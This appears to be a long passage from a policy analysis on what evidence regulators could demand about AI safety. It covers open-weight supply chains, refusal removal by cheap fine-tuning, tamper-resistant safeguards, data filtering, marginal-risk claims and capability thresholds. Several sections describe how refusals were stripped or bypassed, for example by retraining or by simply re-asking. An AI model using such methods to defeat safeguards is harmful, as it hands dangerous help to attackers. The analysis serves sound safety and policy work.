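That situation may be closer than it looked in 2025. In a report of 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) describe an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. An American frontier developer had found that it could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, a model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees also accuse major Chinese developers of copying abilities by collecting the outputs of American models. A developer that does this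 has a more capable model than its own compute and spending would suggest, because another company paid for part of the work.

#### An agent built from several models

A purchasing agent might use one model to plan, another to read supplier catalogues and a third to place orders. If each model took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, training all three took 1.2 × 10²⁶, but none of them reaches California's threshold on its own. The company that assembled the agent may not have trained any of the models.

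Ball and Ramakrishnan give a more worrying example, in which a highly capable agent with no dangerous biological knowledge is combined with a much weaker model that has that knowledge. Each model could pass its own tests, although the pair might pose a serious risk. A company-based law would cover the combination if a large developer built it. If a startup built it, probably only a use-based rule would apply, and only if lawmakers had listed the use.

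### Evidence along the supply chain

Use-based rules put the burden on a company that may know little about the model it has bought or downloaded. The congressional committees looked at three such companies. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that two of them, Airbnb and DoorDash, had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. A company in that position has no contract that would let it demand test results.

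Anysphere's Composer 2 model shows how quickly a developer's evidence can stop applying. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the team chose Kimi partly for its coding knowledge and for how well it predicted the company's own code. The team then trained the model further, first on a large body of data, mostly code, and then by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for good solutions to tasks in simulated Cursor sessions.

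During that second stage, the model sometimes began writing long passages of reasoning in code comments or using only the terminal. The team monitored for such habits and occasionally added rewards to correct them. Moonshot could not have tested for behaviour that first appeared in Cursor's training, but only Moonshot knows exactly what went into the original model.

A Cursor employee said that roughly a quarter of Composer 2's pretraining came from the base model, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. By the employee's estimate, Cursor used about three times the original compute, so it would be responsible for the new version as its provider.

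That rule works for Cursor, but the amount of retraining is a poor measure of how much old evidence it invalidates. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the committees' account, Zhipu's newest model refused about 95% of harmful requests as released, but only 3% to 6% after a modification that cost an estimated $4,400. The modification took very little compute but invalidated the refusal claim, while Zhipu's records of its training data would still have been accurate. It would make more sense for the law to require fine-tuners to review the original developer's claims and retest each one their changes could affect.

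None of this helps a buyer who doesn't know where the model came from. Composer 2's origin became public only after an outside developer identified it. Moonshot said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that Cursor used Kimi through another company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised partnership. A bank whose programmers used Composer might not have known that it needed evidence from Moonshot or Fireworks.

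*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees want a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials". To be useful for assurance, a bill of materials would need to list each model's exact version, who changed it, and which test results predate the changes. With only a list of names, the bank would know whom to ask but not whether the answers still applied after the changes.

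Airbnb has evidence that no developer could supply. It runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. Each day, one handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the committees accept that hosting in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. But the servers' location doesn't show whether the summaries are accurate. If one summary in 1,000 left out a safety complaint, there would be 250 such omissions a day, and only Airbnb can find out whether its staff would notice them.

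DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, each costing at least $5,000 to run. Uren (2026) reports that the company told the committees it treats the models' inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks downloaded files with cryptographic hashes. A matching hash shows that DoorDash received the file it meant to download, but not whether the model is faulty. Distrusting outputs is more useful because DoorDash can test its own guardrails without knowing how the model was trained.

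Uren finds DoorDash's approach reassuring and the committees' account of the security risks "a bit handwavy". The committees warn that ordinary evaluations may miss problems, but as he notes, that is true of any AI system. They also cite one specific finding, that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. A food-delivery company has little reason to test for that, but a government laboratory could run the tests once and publish the results. The committees recommend systematic evaluation of Chinese models.

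### One model in three settings

What an operator needs to prove depends on what happens after the model makes a mistake. Suppose the same model is used in a coding tool, a medical service that sorts patients by urgency, and a controller for part of a power grid, and that it makes a mistake once in every 200 decisions in all three. The coding tool produces five bad edits in every 1,000. The medical service, with 10,000 patients a day, misjudges 50 of them. The controller, which sends a command every four seconds, sends 108 bad commands a day. (These figures are invented.)

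| Setting | A serious mistake | The claim to prove | Evidence that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tool | New code with a security hole | Reviewers and automated checks catch nearly all such holes before release | Trials with flaws planted in real projects |
| Medical service | A heart attack ranked as routine | The service almost never ranks an emergency as routine | Past cases from the same clinics, then supervised use |
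| Power-grid controller | A command that would overload a line | Nothing the model sends can push a line past its limit | Tests of the device that blocks such commands |

In the power-grid case, the best evidence is mostly about the blocking device, not the model. An engineer could replace the model with a program that deliberately sends bad commands and see whether the device stops them. If it does, the operator can change models without repeating that test, but would still need to show that the controller responds quickly enough when a line fails.

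A medical service that uses a model to rank patients by urgency needs evidence of how well the model ranks patients like its own, because a wrong ranking looks much like a right one. An overall accuracy score isn't enough, since it counts all errors equally. Ranking 50 routine cases as urgent would waste doctors' time, but ranking 50 emergencies as routine could kill people.

Cursor has done something similar for coding. It found that public benchmarks often correlate only loosely with a model's usefulness, so it built its own from its engineers' sessions. The median task in its benchmark involves changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public tests. The results are good evidence for a programmer choosing a coding tool but of almost no use to the hospital.

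### People who ignore the law

A regulator can find all three operators in the table, and all three want their systems to work. People who want to make weapons are a harder case for use-based rules, as they were for Espinel's principle of tying responsibility to conduct.

Supporters can answer that someone who ignores the law still needs goods or services from people who obey it. Someone who designs a dangerous DNA sequence usually has to order the DNA. A law could require DNA manufacturers to screen orders and prove that the screening works, whichever model designed the sequence and whether or not its weights were public. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about email is similar, since the provider can block a harmful link without knowing who wrote the message.

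The South Korean bank breaches of autumn 2026 show both the appeal and the difficulty of regulating companies or uses instead of models. The committees cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A rule about the use of AI would probably not have restrained that attacker. A duty on the banks to test their defences against AI-assisted attacks might have helped, and it would have applied equally if the attacker had used an American model. But a bank can need months to replace old software, and in that time a developer can publish a stronger model.

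Some misuse never passes through a business that could stop it. A trained biologist who already has a pathogen and wants advice on growing it may not need to order anything suspicious. If the model runs on the biologist's own computer, only the developer could have tested it for this misuse beforehand, and Slater's test of knowledge and control also places the duty on the developer. A law built around uses would therefore still have to require developers to prove claims about this kind of misuse before release. That requirement would have to cover small firms and university groups as well as the companies that spend $1 billion a year.

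## What can be proved about safeguards once weights are public

A developer that has to prove its claims before publishing a model must first work out which of its safeguards will still exist afterwards.

| Safeguard | What happens on release | What the developer can still show |
|---|---|---|
| Account monitoring and bans | Nobody applies them to private copies | Nothing about people who run their own copy |
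| Filters on inputs and outputs | Users can leave them out | That the filters work for people who keep them |
| Trained refusals | They come with the model, but users can train them away | How the model behaves as supplied |
| Knowledge missing from the training data | The gap comes with the model, and filling it takes data and effort | How well the gap held against particular attempts to fill it |

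*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the loss of server-side safeguards as permanent. Any proof must therefore rely on the lower half of the table, or on what the model can do with no safeguards.

### How long refusals last

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, gave altered versions of open-weight models prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. The models answered, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a syndicated report in The Irish Times. The Financial Times also removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered copy then answered questions that the original had refused.

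The tests show that refusals are easy to remove. These results are weaker evidence of harm, because the report doesn't say how many of the answers were correct or would have helped a criminal who could already use a search engine.

Most people who want an unguarded model don't need to alter one, since others have already published altered copies. The creator of one free tool told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 such models, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times in total. These are his own figures, and the download count may include repeat downloads by the same person.

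Researchers at Waterloo and FAR.AI also defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times, without altering the model.

Google told the Financial Times that the removal of refusals was a known challenge for all open models, and that it evaluates its own models for safety before launch. A person close to Meta said the company assesses what its models can do before releasing them, but neither company claimed that its models' refusals would last.

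The safety gap is the difference between a model's dangerous abilities with and without its safeguards. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from FAR.AI, reports that this gap often widens as models get larger. If that holds generally, regulators will learn the least from refusal tests on the largest models, which are also the most important to assess.

### Safeguards built to resist retraining

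Some researchers have tried to make refusals or gaps in knowledge hard to train away. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented a method for restricting a model's knowledge of weapons and described it as the first to hold up under demanding attacks. Its developers tried 28 attacks, most of them variations on fine-tuning, and claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps. (A step is one small update to the model's parameters.)

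Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested that defence and another. They used the models the inventors had released and mostly kept to the kinds of attack the inventors said the defences could resist. Small changes to the set-up still gave very different results. For one defence, randomising the order of the training examples, which the original test had fixed, could be enough to make it fail, even with the same model, code and other settings. Slightly different wording in the test questions also changed the scores.

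If a law had named the original test, both defences might have passed it. A durability test probably needs repeated runs and several kinds of modification, carried out by people who want the defence to fail. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found a similar weakness in newer work, where defences built against one kind of modification failed against simpler kinds.

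Qi and colleagues want developers to make narrower claims about such defences, but they don't conclude that the defences are worthless. They give the example of burglar-resistant safes with a TL-15 rating, which can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. An AI developer could similarly state which modifications its safeguard resists, for how long and at what cost to the attacker.

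A claim like this is less useful for a model. Fifteen minutes of resistance helps protect a safe because someone may come home and interrupt the burglar, but a person who downloads a model can work on removing its safeguards for years. Once one person succeeds and shares the modified copy, everyone else can download it, so the best attacker's skill matters much more than the average attacker's.

#### Leaving the knowledge out

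In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning dangerous material by filtering text on dual-use biology out of the training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two keywords from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. A gentler version used a second program to review some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

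The filtered models knew much less about the removed topics, and the researchers found no loss of ability elsewhere. The models also substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text related to biological threats. Earlier defences had generally failed within several hundred steps.

This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can keep working after a model's weights are released, but it covers a fairly weak attacker. The models had trained on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as much text as the attackers used. The models were small, and the tests used harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied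 information.

How much data a developer removes also matters. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it filtered the training data for hazardous content and roughly halved several biology-related datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not halved, and found that the two did about equally well on biology tests. Both gpt-oss and the *Deep Ignorance* models were trained on filtered data, so a regulator who knew only that would have learned very little about which of them lacked the hazardous knowledge.

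*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that even successfully removing information from a model does not prove that the model resists tampering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the real-world effect of all these methods as a key gap in the evidence.

For some narrow scientific models, leaving data out of training may be the main safeguard available, since a model that continues genetic sequences can't refuse a request the way a chatbot can. The Arc Institute excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants from Evo 2's training data for this reason. A regulator would need to know how much work it takes to put that knowledge back.

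### The same test result for two systems

Suppose two companies train identical models to refuse harmful requests. One hosts its model and the other publishes the weights. Testers make 3,000 independent attempts to get harmful help from each model, and every attempt fails. (This example is invented.)

A safeguard that never fails in 3,000 test attempts could still have a failure rate above zero. If it fails with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. So the testers can be 95% confident that the safeguard fails no more than about once in 1,000 attempts. The table shows what could happen if the true rate is at that limit.

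| Who is trying | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted user whom the company bans after 20 attempts | 20 | 1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2% |
| The same person with ten accounts | 200 | 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18% |
| Someone with a private copy | 5,000 | 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99% |

These figures depend on several assumptions:

- Each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success.
- The testers tried as hard, and as cleverly, as a real attacker would.
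- One success is enough, and the attacker can recognise it.
- The hosted company notices every attempt and bans the user on time.
- The person with the private copy doesn't modify it.

The last assumption is very generous to the open-weight company. Someone who removes the refusals may succeed on the first attempt, which would make the 3,000 failed attempts irrelevant. But the 99% figure is not a prediction, because the true failure rate could be far below 0.1% and the test is too small to show it.

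To support a 2% limit for someone who makes 5,000 attempts, the open-weight company would have to show that the safeguard fails no more than about four times in a million. That would take around 740,000 attempts without a failure, and the result would still cover only the unmodified model.

The hosted company's claim is also limited, because the 2% applies to one user with one account. If 1,000 hostile users each made 20 attempts, about 20 of them could succeed. The company could say that a given user is unlikely to get help, but not that nobody will.

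### Testing what a modified model can do

Since refusals can't support the claim, an open-weight developer can try to show that the model wouldn't help much without them. OpenAI attempted this before it released gpt-oss. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether an adversary could retrain the larger model to reach the company's "High" level of capability in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. In biology, High means a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the novice could get elsewhere.

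To answer them, Wallace and colleagues attacked gpt-oss themselves. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They retrained copies of the model with OpenAI's own best methods, to stop them refusing requests and to make them as capable as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI didn't release these copies.

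One biology test shows that a refusal score can be misleading. The released model scored zero on written questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer, while the retrained copy scored higher than human experts. Even the retrained copy did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, which depends more on practical experience.

The retrained copy did slightly better than OpenAI's hosted o3 model on one of the company's own biology tests and worse on the rest. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. Retraining made little difference to hacking, where the original model rarely refused anyway. Without hints, every model tested failed all the simulated network attacks. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High, and the company published the weights.

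But a model that rarely succeeds can still succeed if it gets enough attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve 75% of the puzzles. They note that a well-resourced attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, while someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed. Private attempts are therefore most useful to an attacker who can also check the results in private. In biology, checking may take a laboratory and several weeks.

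The study supports the claim that in August 2025, OpenAI's own specialists, with their best methods and a large budget, could not bring gpt-oss up to High capability in biology or hacking. This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, but it does not cover attackers with better data, methods nobody had invented yet, or more elaborate tools than the simple ones tested. Wallace and colleagues also say that restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have improved the model further.

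Few developers have published anything similar. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identified no other frontier open-weight release with reported tests of this kind. It also found that research on tampering has mostly focused on fine-tuning, although attackers have other ways to change a model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found little evidence in public documents that leading open-weight developers rigorously test their models with the safeguards removed. They may do so privately, but private tests can't satisfy an assurance requirement.

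Better tests wouldn't remove all the uncertainty. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it remains unclear how to estimate a model's worst behaviour rigorously when people can tamper with it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) asks how anyone can know that a release is too risky if evaluations are better at raising alarms than at giving assurance. Although one successful attack proves that a model can be dangerous, a regulator can learn mostly about the attackers from a failed one.

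One response is to leave a wider margin for error. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers of open-weight models set more cautious capability limits than developers of hosted models, because safeguards on hosted models can reduce some of the risk. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). Z.AI publishes leading open-weight models, so the recommendation is hard to dismiss as the view of companies that keep their weights private. However, the congressional committees reported that one cheap modification removed most of the refusals from Z.AI's newest model.

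Cost is a serious problem for smaller developers. For the hypothetical 40-person firm with $30 million in annual revenue, a $1 million attack on its own model would take more than 3% of that revenue. The university group probably couldn't afford one. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to open-weight models near the frontier in risky areas, which exempts most small developers but also exempts the occasional dangerous small model.

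### Low marginal risk, and compared with what

A developer whose model is fairly capable can instead claim that publishing it adds little marginal risk, and OpenAI also relied on this claim. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On most biology tests, at least one of these models already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. In outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the retrained copy of gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing.

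The comparison was uneven because OpenAI retrained its own model but not the rival models. That probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, since the rival models would have done better after the same retraining. An error in that direction is tolerable in a safety claim. A developer that retrained the rival models and tested its own with refusals in place could produce a reassuring but uninformative result.

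Whether an open-weight model adds a new ability can depend on which models it is compared with. In 2026, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when released, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. GLM-5.2 therefore added something relative to other open models, but relative to the best hosted models it added only wider and less supervised access to an existing ability.

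If an open-weight developer uses hosted models as the baseline, it also has to assume that attackers can get harmful help from them. For biology, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse, as a stand-in for what someone could get by defeating the hosted model's safeguards. This assumption becomes weaker as those safeguards improve, so the marginal risk of an open-weight release could rise because another company improved its filters.

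Scores also leave out price. AISI compared the cost of DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks that both solved every time. DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Claude cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. If both models can do a task, an attacker with a fixed budget can make far more attempts with the cheaper one.

#### A baseline that rises

Each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed GLM-5.2. The Decoder reported that British and American government testers found Kimi K3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2, though still far behind the leading American models. Its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks. A developer with a model as strong as Kimi K3 could then say that its own release would add nothing to the baseline.

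Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Five open-weight releases in its May 2026 data show how small gains in capability add up.

| Model | Released | Score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (July version) | July 2025 | 145.8 | |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 1.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 149.9 | 1.7 |
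| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 1.7 |

A rule that allowed any release within two points of the best existing open model would have passed the last four models in the table, which together raised the score by 5.8 points in nine months. For scale, Epoch AI compares an eight-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The index measures general ability, not danger. Each score is also uncertain by several points, which makes the problem worse because a developer could truthfully report that its model was within the margin of error of the previous one.

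Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could push open models to High or beyond without any one of them making a clear jump. They recommend assessing absolute as well as marginal risk. A law could set a ceiling that applies regardless of what other models can do, or it could compare every release with the tools available on a fixed date. A ceiling would be simpler to explain, but it would also block a model that added no risk because others had already passed the ceiling. Its developer would object, with some justification, that keeping the model private made nobody safer.

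The marginal test also favors the developer that releases second. If two companies finish equally capable models in the same week, the first to publish adds all the risk and the second adds almost none, although both made the same decision. A regulator could reduce this problem by comparing each model with those available when its developer applied to release it, and by assessing applications from the same month together.

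#### How far behind open models are

The gap between open and hosted models affects both kinds of claim. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by four months on average since January. For each day, it took the best open model and found the most recent date when no leading model was significantly better. The lag was six months under a stricter rule, which required the open model to have a higher estimated score than the model it was catching up to.

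AISI tested only hacking. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as hosted models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. In October 2026, the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on a separate hacking index, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

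These estimates are imprecise. Epoch AI thinks its figure may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies sometimes hold back their strongest models. AISI made no special effort to bring out the open models' abilities, so it probably underestimated them slightly. A reasonable estimate of the gap is four to seven months, depending on the task, although Raschka's December ranking put the closest open model only about three months behind.

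When a company discovers that its hosted model can find serious software flaws, this lag gives defenders such as banks and hospitals perhaps half a year to repair their systems before people can run a similar model without supervision. An open-weight developer could include evidence that defenders had made enough of these repairs before it released its own model. That claim would be about the defenders' systems, so the developer would need evidence from organizations it doesn't control.

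A lag does not show whether an open model is dangerous. In October 2026 Epoch AI also reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Such attacks would threaten anyone running an out-of-date version of Firefox, even though the model was half a year behind the frontier.

### Hosted safeguards also fail

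Supporters of open weights have a fair reply to much of this, since people also defeat the safeguards on hosted models, as MacCarthy and Gomes pointed out. Qi and colleagues add that misuse of hosted models may be hard to monitor. It would be unreasonable to demand worst-case evidence from open-weight developers while accepting a refusal rate from everyone else.

Developers that host their models need more evidence. But because they can still repair their safeguards after release, their claims can also include how quickly they find and fix failures.

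Theft is a harder problem for hosted developers. If someone steals a model's weights, the thief has what an open-weight developer would have given away, and every safeguard on the company's servers becomes irrelevant. The invented hosted company above claimed that one user had at most a 2% chance of success. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that someone steals the weights and passes them on, in which case an attacker succeeds 99% of the time. The overall figure is then:

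0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 99% ≈ 12%

Most of that comes from theft, so improving the filters further would hardly lower it. The 10% figure is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real probability of theft. But evidence from a developer that hosts its model is incomplete unless it also covers how well the developer protects the weights. SB 53 already requires the largest developers to describe that protection.

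A single rule could reasonably require every developer to show what its model can do with the safeguards off, after a serious attempt to bring out dangerous abilities. Companies that host their models can run that test as easily as open-weight developers, and OpenAI already had a version of o3 that didn't refuse. If the test showed little danger, both kinds of developer could rely on the result. If it showed serious danger, a company hosting its model could still argue that its filters, monitoring and security make the model safe enough, while an open-weight developer would have to show low marginal risk or keep the weights private.

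## How the evidence needed changes as models grow more capable

A test with the safeguards switched off can settle a developer's safety case quickly, but only while the model does badly on it. As models improve, developers need different arguments, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes the first change. A developer can begin with an inability argument, that the model lacks the skill to help anyone cause a particular harm. Once the model has that skill, the developer has to argue that its safeguards stop people from using the skill to cause harm.

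A filter that blocks users' dangerous requests does little to stop a model from taking harmful steps nobody asked for. The developer of a capable agent therefore also has to argue that the model wouldn't take such steps (a disposition argument).

| Argument | Typical evidence | Main assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability: the model can't do it | Tests of dangerous abilities with safeguards off, and trials with people | The testers brought out the model's best, on tasks that resemble the real one | The model does well, or the developer can no longer rule out that it would |
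| Safeguards: it could, but people can't use it that way | Attacks by paid testers, and records of bans and repairs | The testers are at least as good as the real attackers | Someone finds a cheap way around the safeguards and the developer can't respond in time |
| Disposition: it could, but wouldn't choose to | Tempting scenarios, incident records and measurements of the model's internal activity | The model behaves in tests as it does in use | The model can recognise a test |

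### Showing that a model can't help

The largest public trial of whether chatbots help novices in a biology laboratory illustrates how hard it is to prove that a model can't help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. The participants had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 only the internet. Nobody taught the participants laboratory techniques or told them which materials to use. The chatbots ran without safety classifiers, so the trial mostly measured what they could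 do, not how well the companies' filters worked.

Three of the tasks formed the core of the workflow: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). In the chatbot group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. More people in the chatbot group also succeeded at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps when the researchers compared the groups step by step. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

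A developer could fairly cite this trial as evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 didn't turn novices into competent virologists, but not as proof that they gave no help. With only nine successes, the results are consistent with anything from the chatbots cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a chatbot that doubled the odds of success. Missing that effect would have falsely reassured the chatbot's developer.

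A law that accepted "no significant difference" as proof of inability would reward developers for running small trials. It would be better to require them to state the largest effect their evidence can't rule out. Hong and colleagues did this in a later analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that a chatbot multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, and probably by no more than 2.6.

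The models also changed between the end of the trial in August 2025 and the publication of its results the following February. Hong and colleagues warn that the findings may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, since people may get better at using chatbots and developers may add specialised tools. But the novices' work was also easier in some ways than it would be in reality, since they didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

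Tests on a computer are much quicker than laboratory trials, but they can give different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to chatbots raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, although novices with and without access scored about the same on long written questions in virology. A developer that could choose its own evidence would presumably submit the laboratory trial. A regulator probably needs both, with the quick test run on every new model and an occasional laboratory trial to show what the quick test's scores mean for people doing laboratory work.

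#### Two thresholds for one model

Most large developers decide in advance which abilities would invalidate an inability argument. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' policies and found such capability thresholds in nine. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop.

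In the model summaries on its *Transparency Hub*, Anthropic (2026) says it treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. For known weapons, the company therefore relies on safeguards, including classifiers that check conversations in real time, while for new weapons it relies on the model's inability to help create them. Experts who tested the model found that it struggled to come up with original ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it had relied on papers' abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without the relevant expertise didn't notice.

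Anthropic hasn't proved that any of its models reaches CB-1. In its summary for Fable 5.1, another September model, it says it is difficult to tell with full confidence whether any model does, but it adds the safeguards anyway. (Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards.) This seems the right way to handle a failing inability argument, because the developer has to act once it can no longer rule out the danger, even if no one has demonstrated it. A law could adopt the same default.

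The inability argument about new weapons is also getting weaker. In June, Anthropic described the CB-2 finding for Mythos 5 as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" in its system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, according to the copy in *Claude Fable 5*. The *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, written by outsiders, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably fell short of CB-2. But the reviewers note that the finding may depend on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. They also think the human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, which could make the model look weaker than it is. They found no sign that Anthropic had asked anyone outside the company to check the finding.

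A developer can also keep making an inability argument by changing the threshold. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' documents, reports that Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold. The old wording concerned models that could help expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Under the new wording, a model would have to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. If ConductAtlas has described the change correctly, the new threshold looks harder to reach, so a reader would need to see both wordings to interpret a model's result.

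Anthropic's threshold for AI research is easier to check. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on a test built from engineering problems that the company's staff had already solved, and Anthropic expects a model that could replace its researchers to score 85%. The 85% figure is debatable, but anyone can see how close the model is to it.

For smaller models, developers often argue by comparison with stronger ones. Anthropic used only automated tests to assess Claude Haiku 5.5 for chemical and biological risks, and concluded that it fell short of CB-2 partly because stronger models had also fallen short. This reasoning is reasonable for a general-purpose model, but not entirely safe. Haiku 5.5 beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences in one part of one test, though it then struggled to use those predictions to design anything. A specialised biological model could do well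 at both prediction and design and still rank far below any chatbot on general ability, so its developer couldn't rely on this kind of comparison at all.

### Showing that safeguards hold

Once a developer concedes that its model could help, it has to prove something about other people's failure to misuse it. Britain's AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps:

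1. State what the safeguards must prevent, preferably including who might attack them and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards. Some block harmful answers, some keep dangerous users out, and some keep the other safeguards working over time.
3. Collect evidence, such as the results of attacks by human testers or automated tools, and have third parties either produce or assess it.
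4. Plan regular reassessments, because people keep finding new jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards).
5. Explain why the evidence and the plan are enough, and let outsiders criticise the explanation.

None of these steps requires a specific test or pass mark, so they could serve as guidance under a technology-neutral duty. They don't cover preventing the theft of model weights, which the developer of a hosted model would have to address separately.

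Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, carry out these steps for an imaginary hosted assistant. The assistant is capable enough to help with a large-scale attack, so its developer can't argue inability. The developer wants to show that the assistant doesn't raise the expected harm above a set threshold, which takes three supporting claims:

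- The assistant could raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one particular route to harm. A novice here has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.
- While the safeguards and the developer's procedures are in place, that help won't push the risk above the threshold.
- The developer will keep the safeguards in place and effective.

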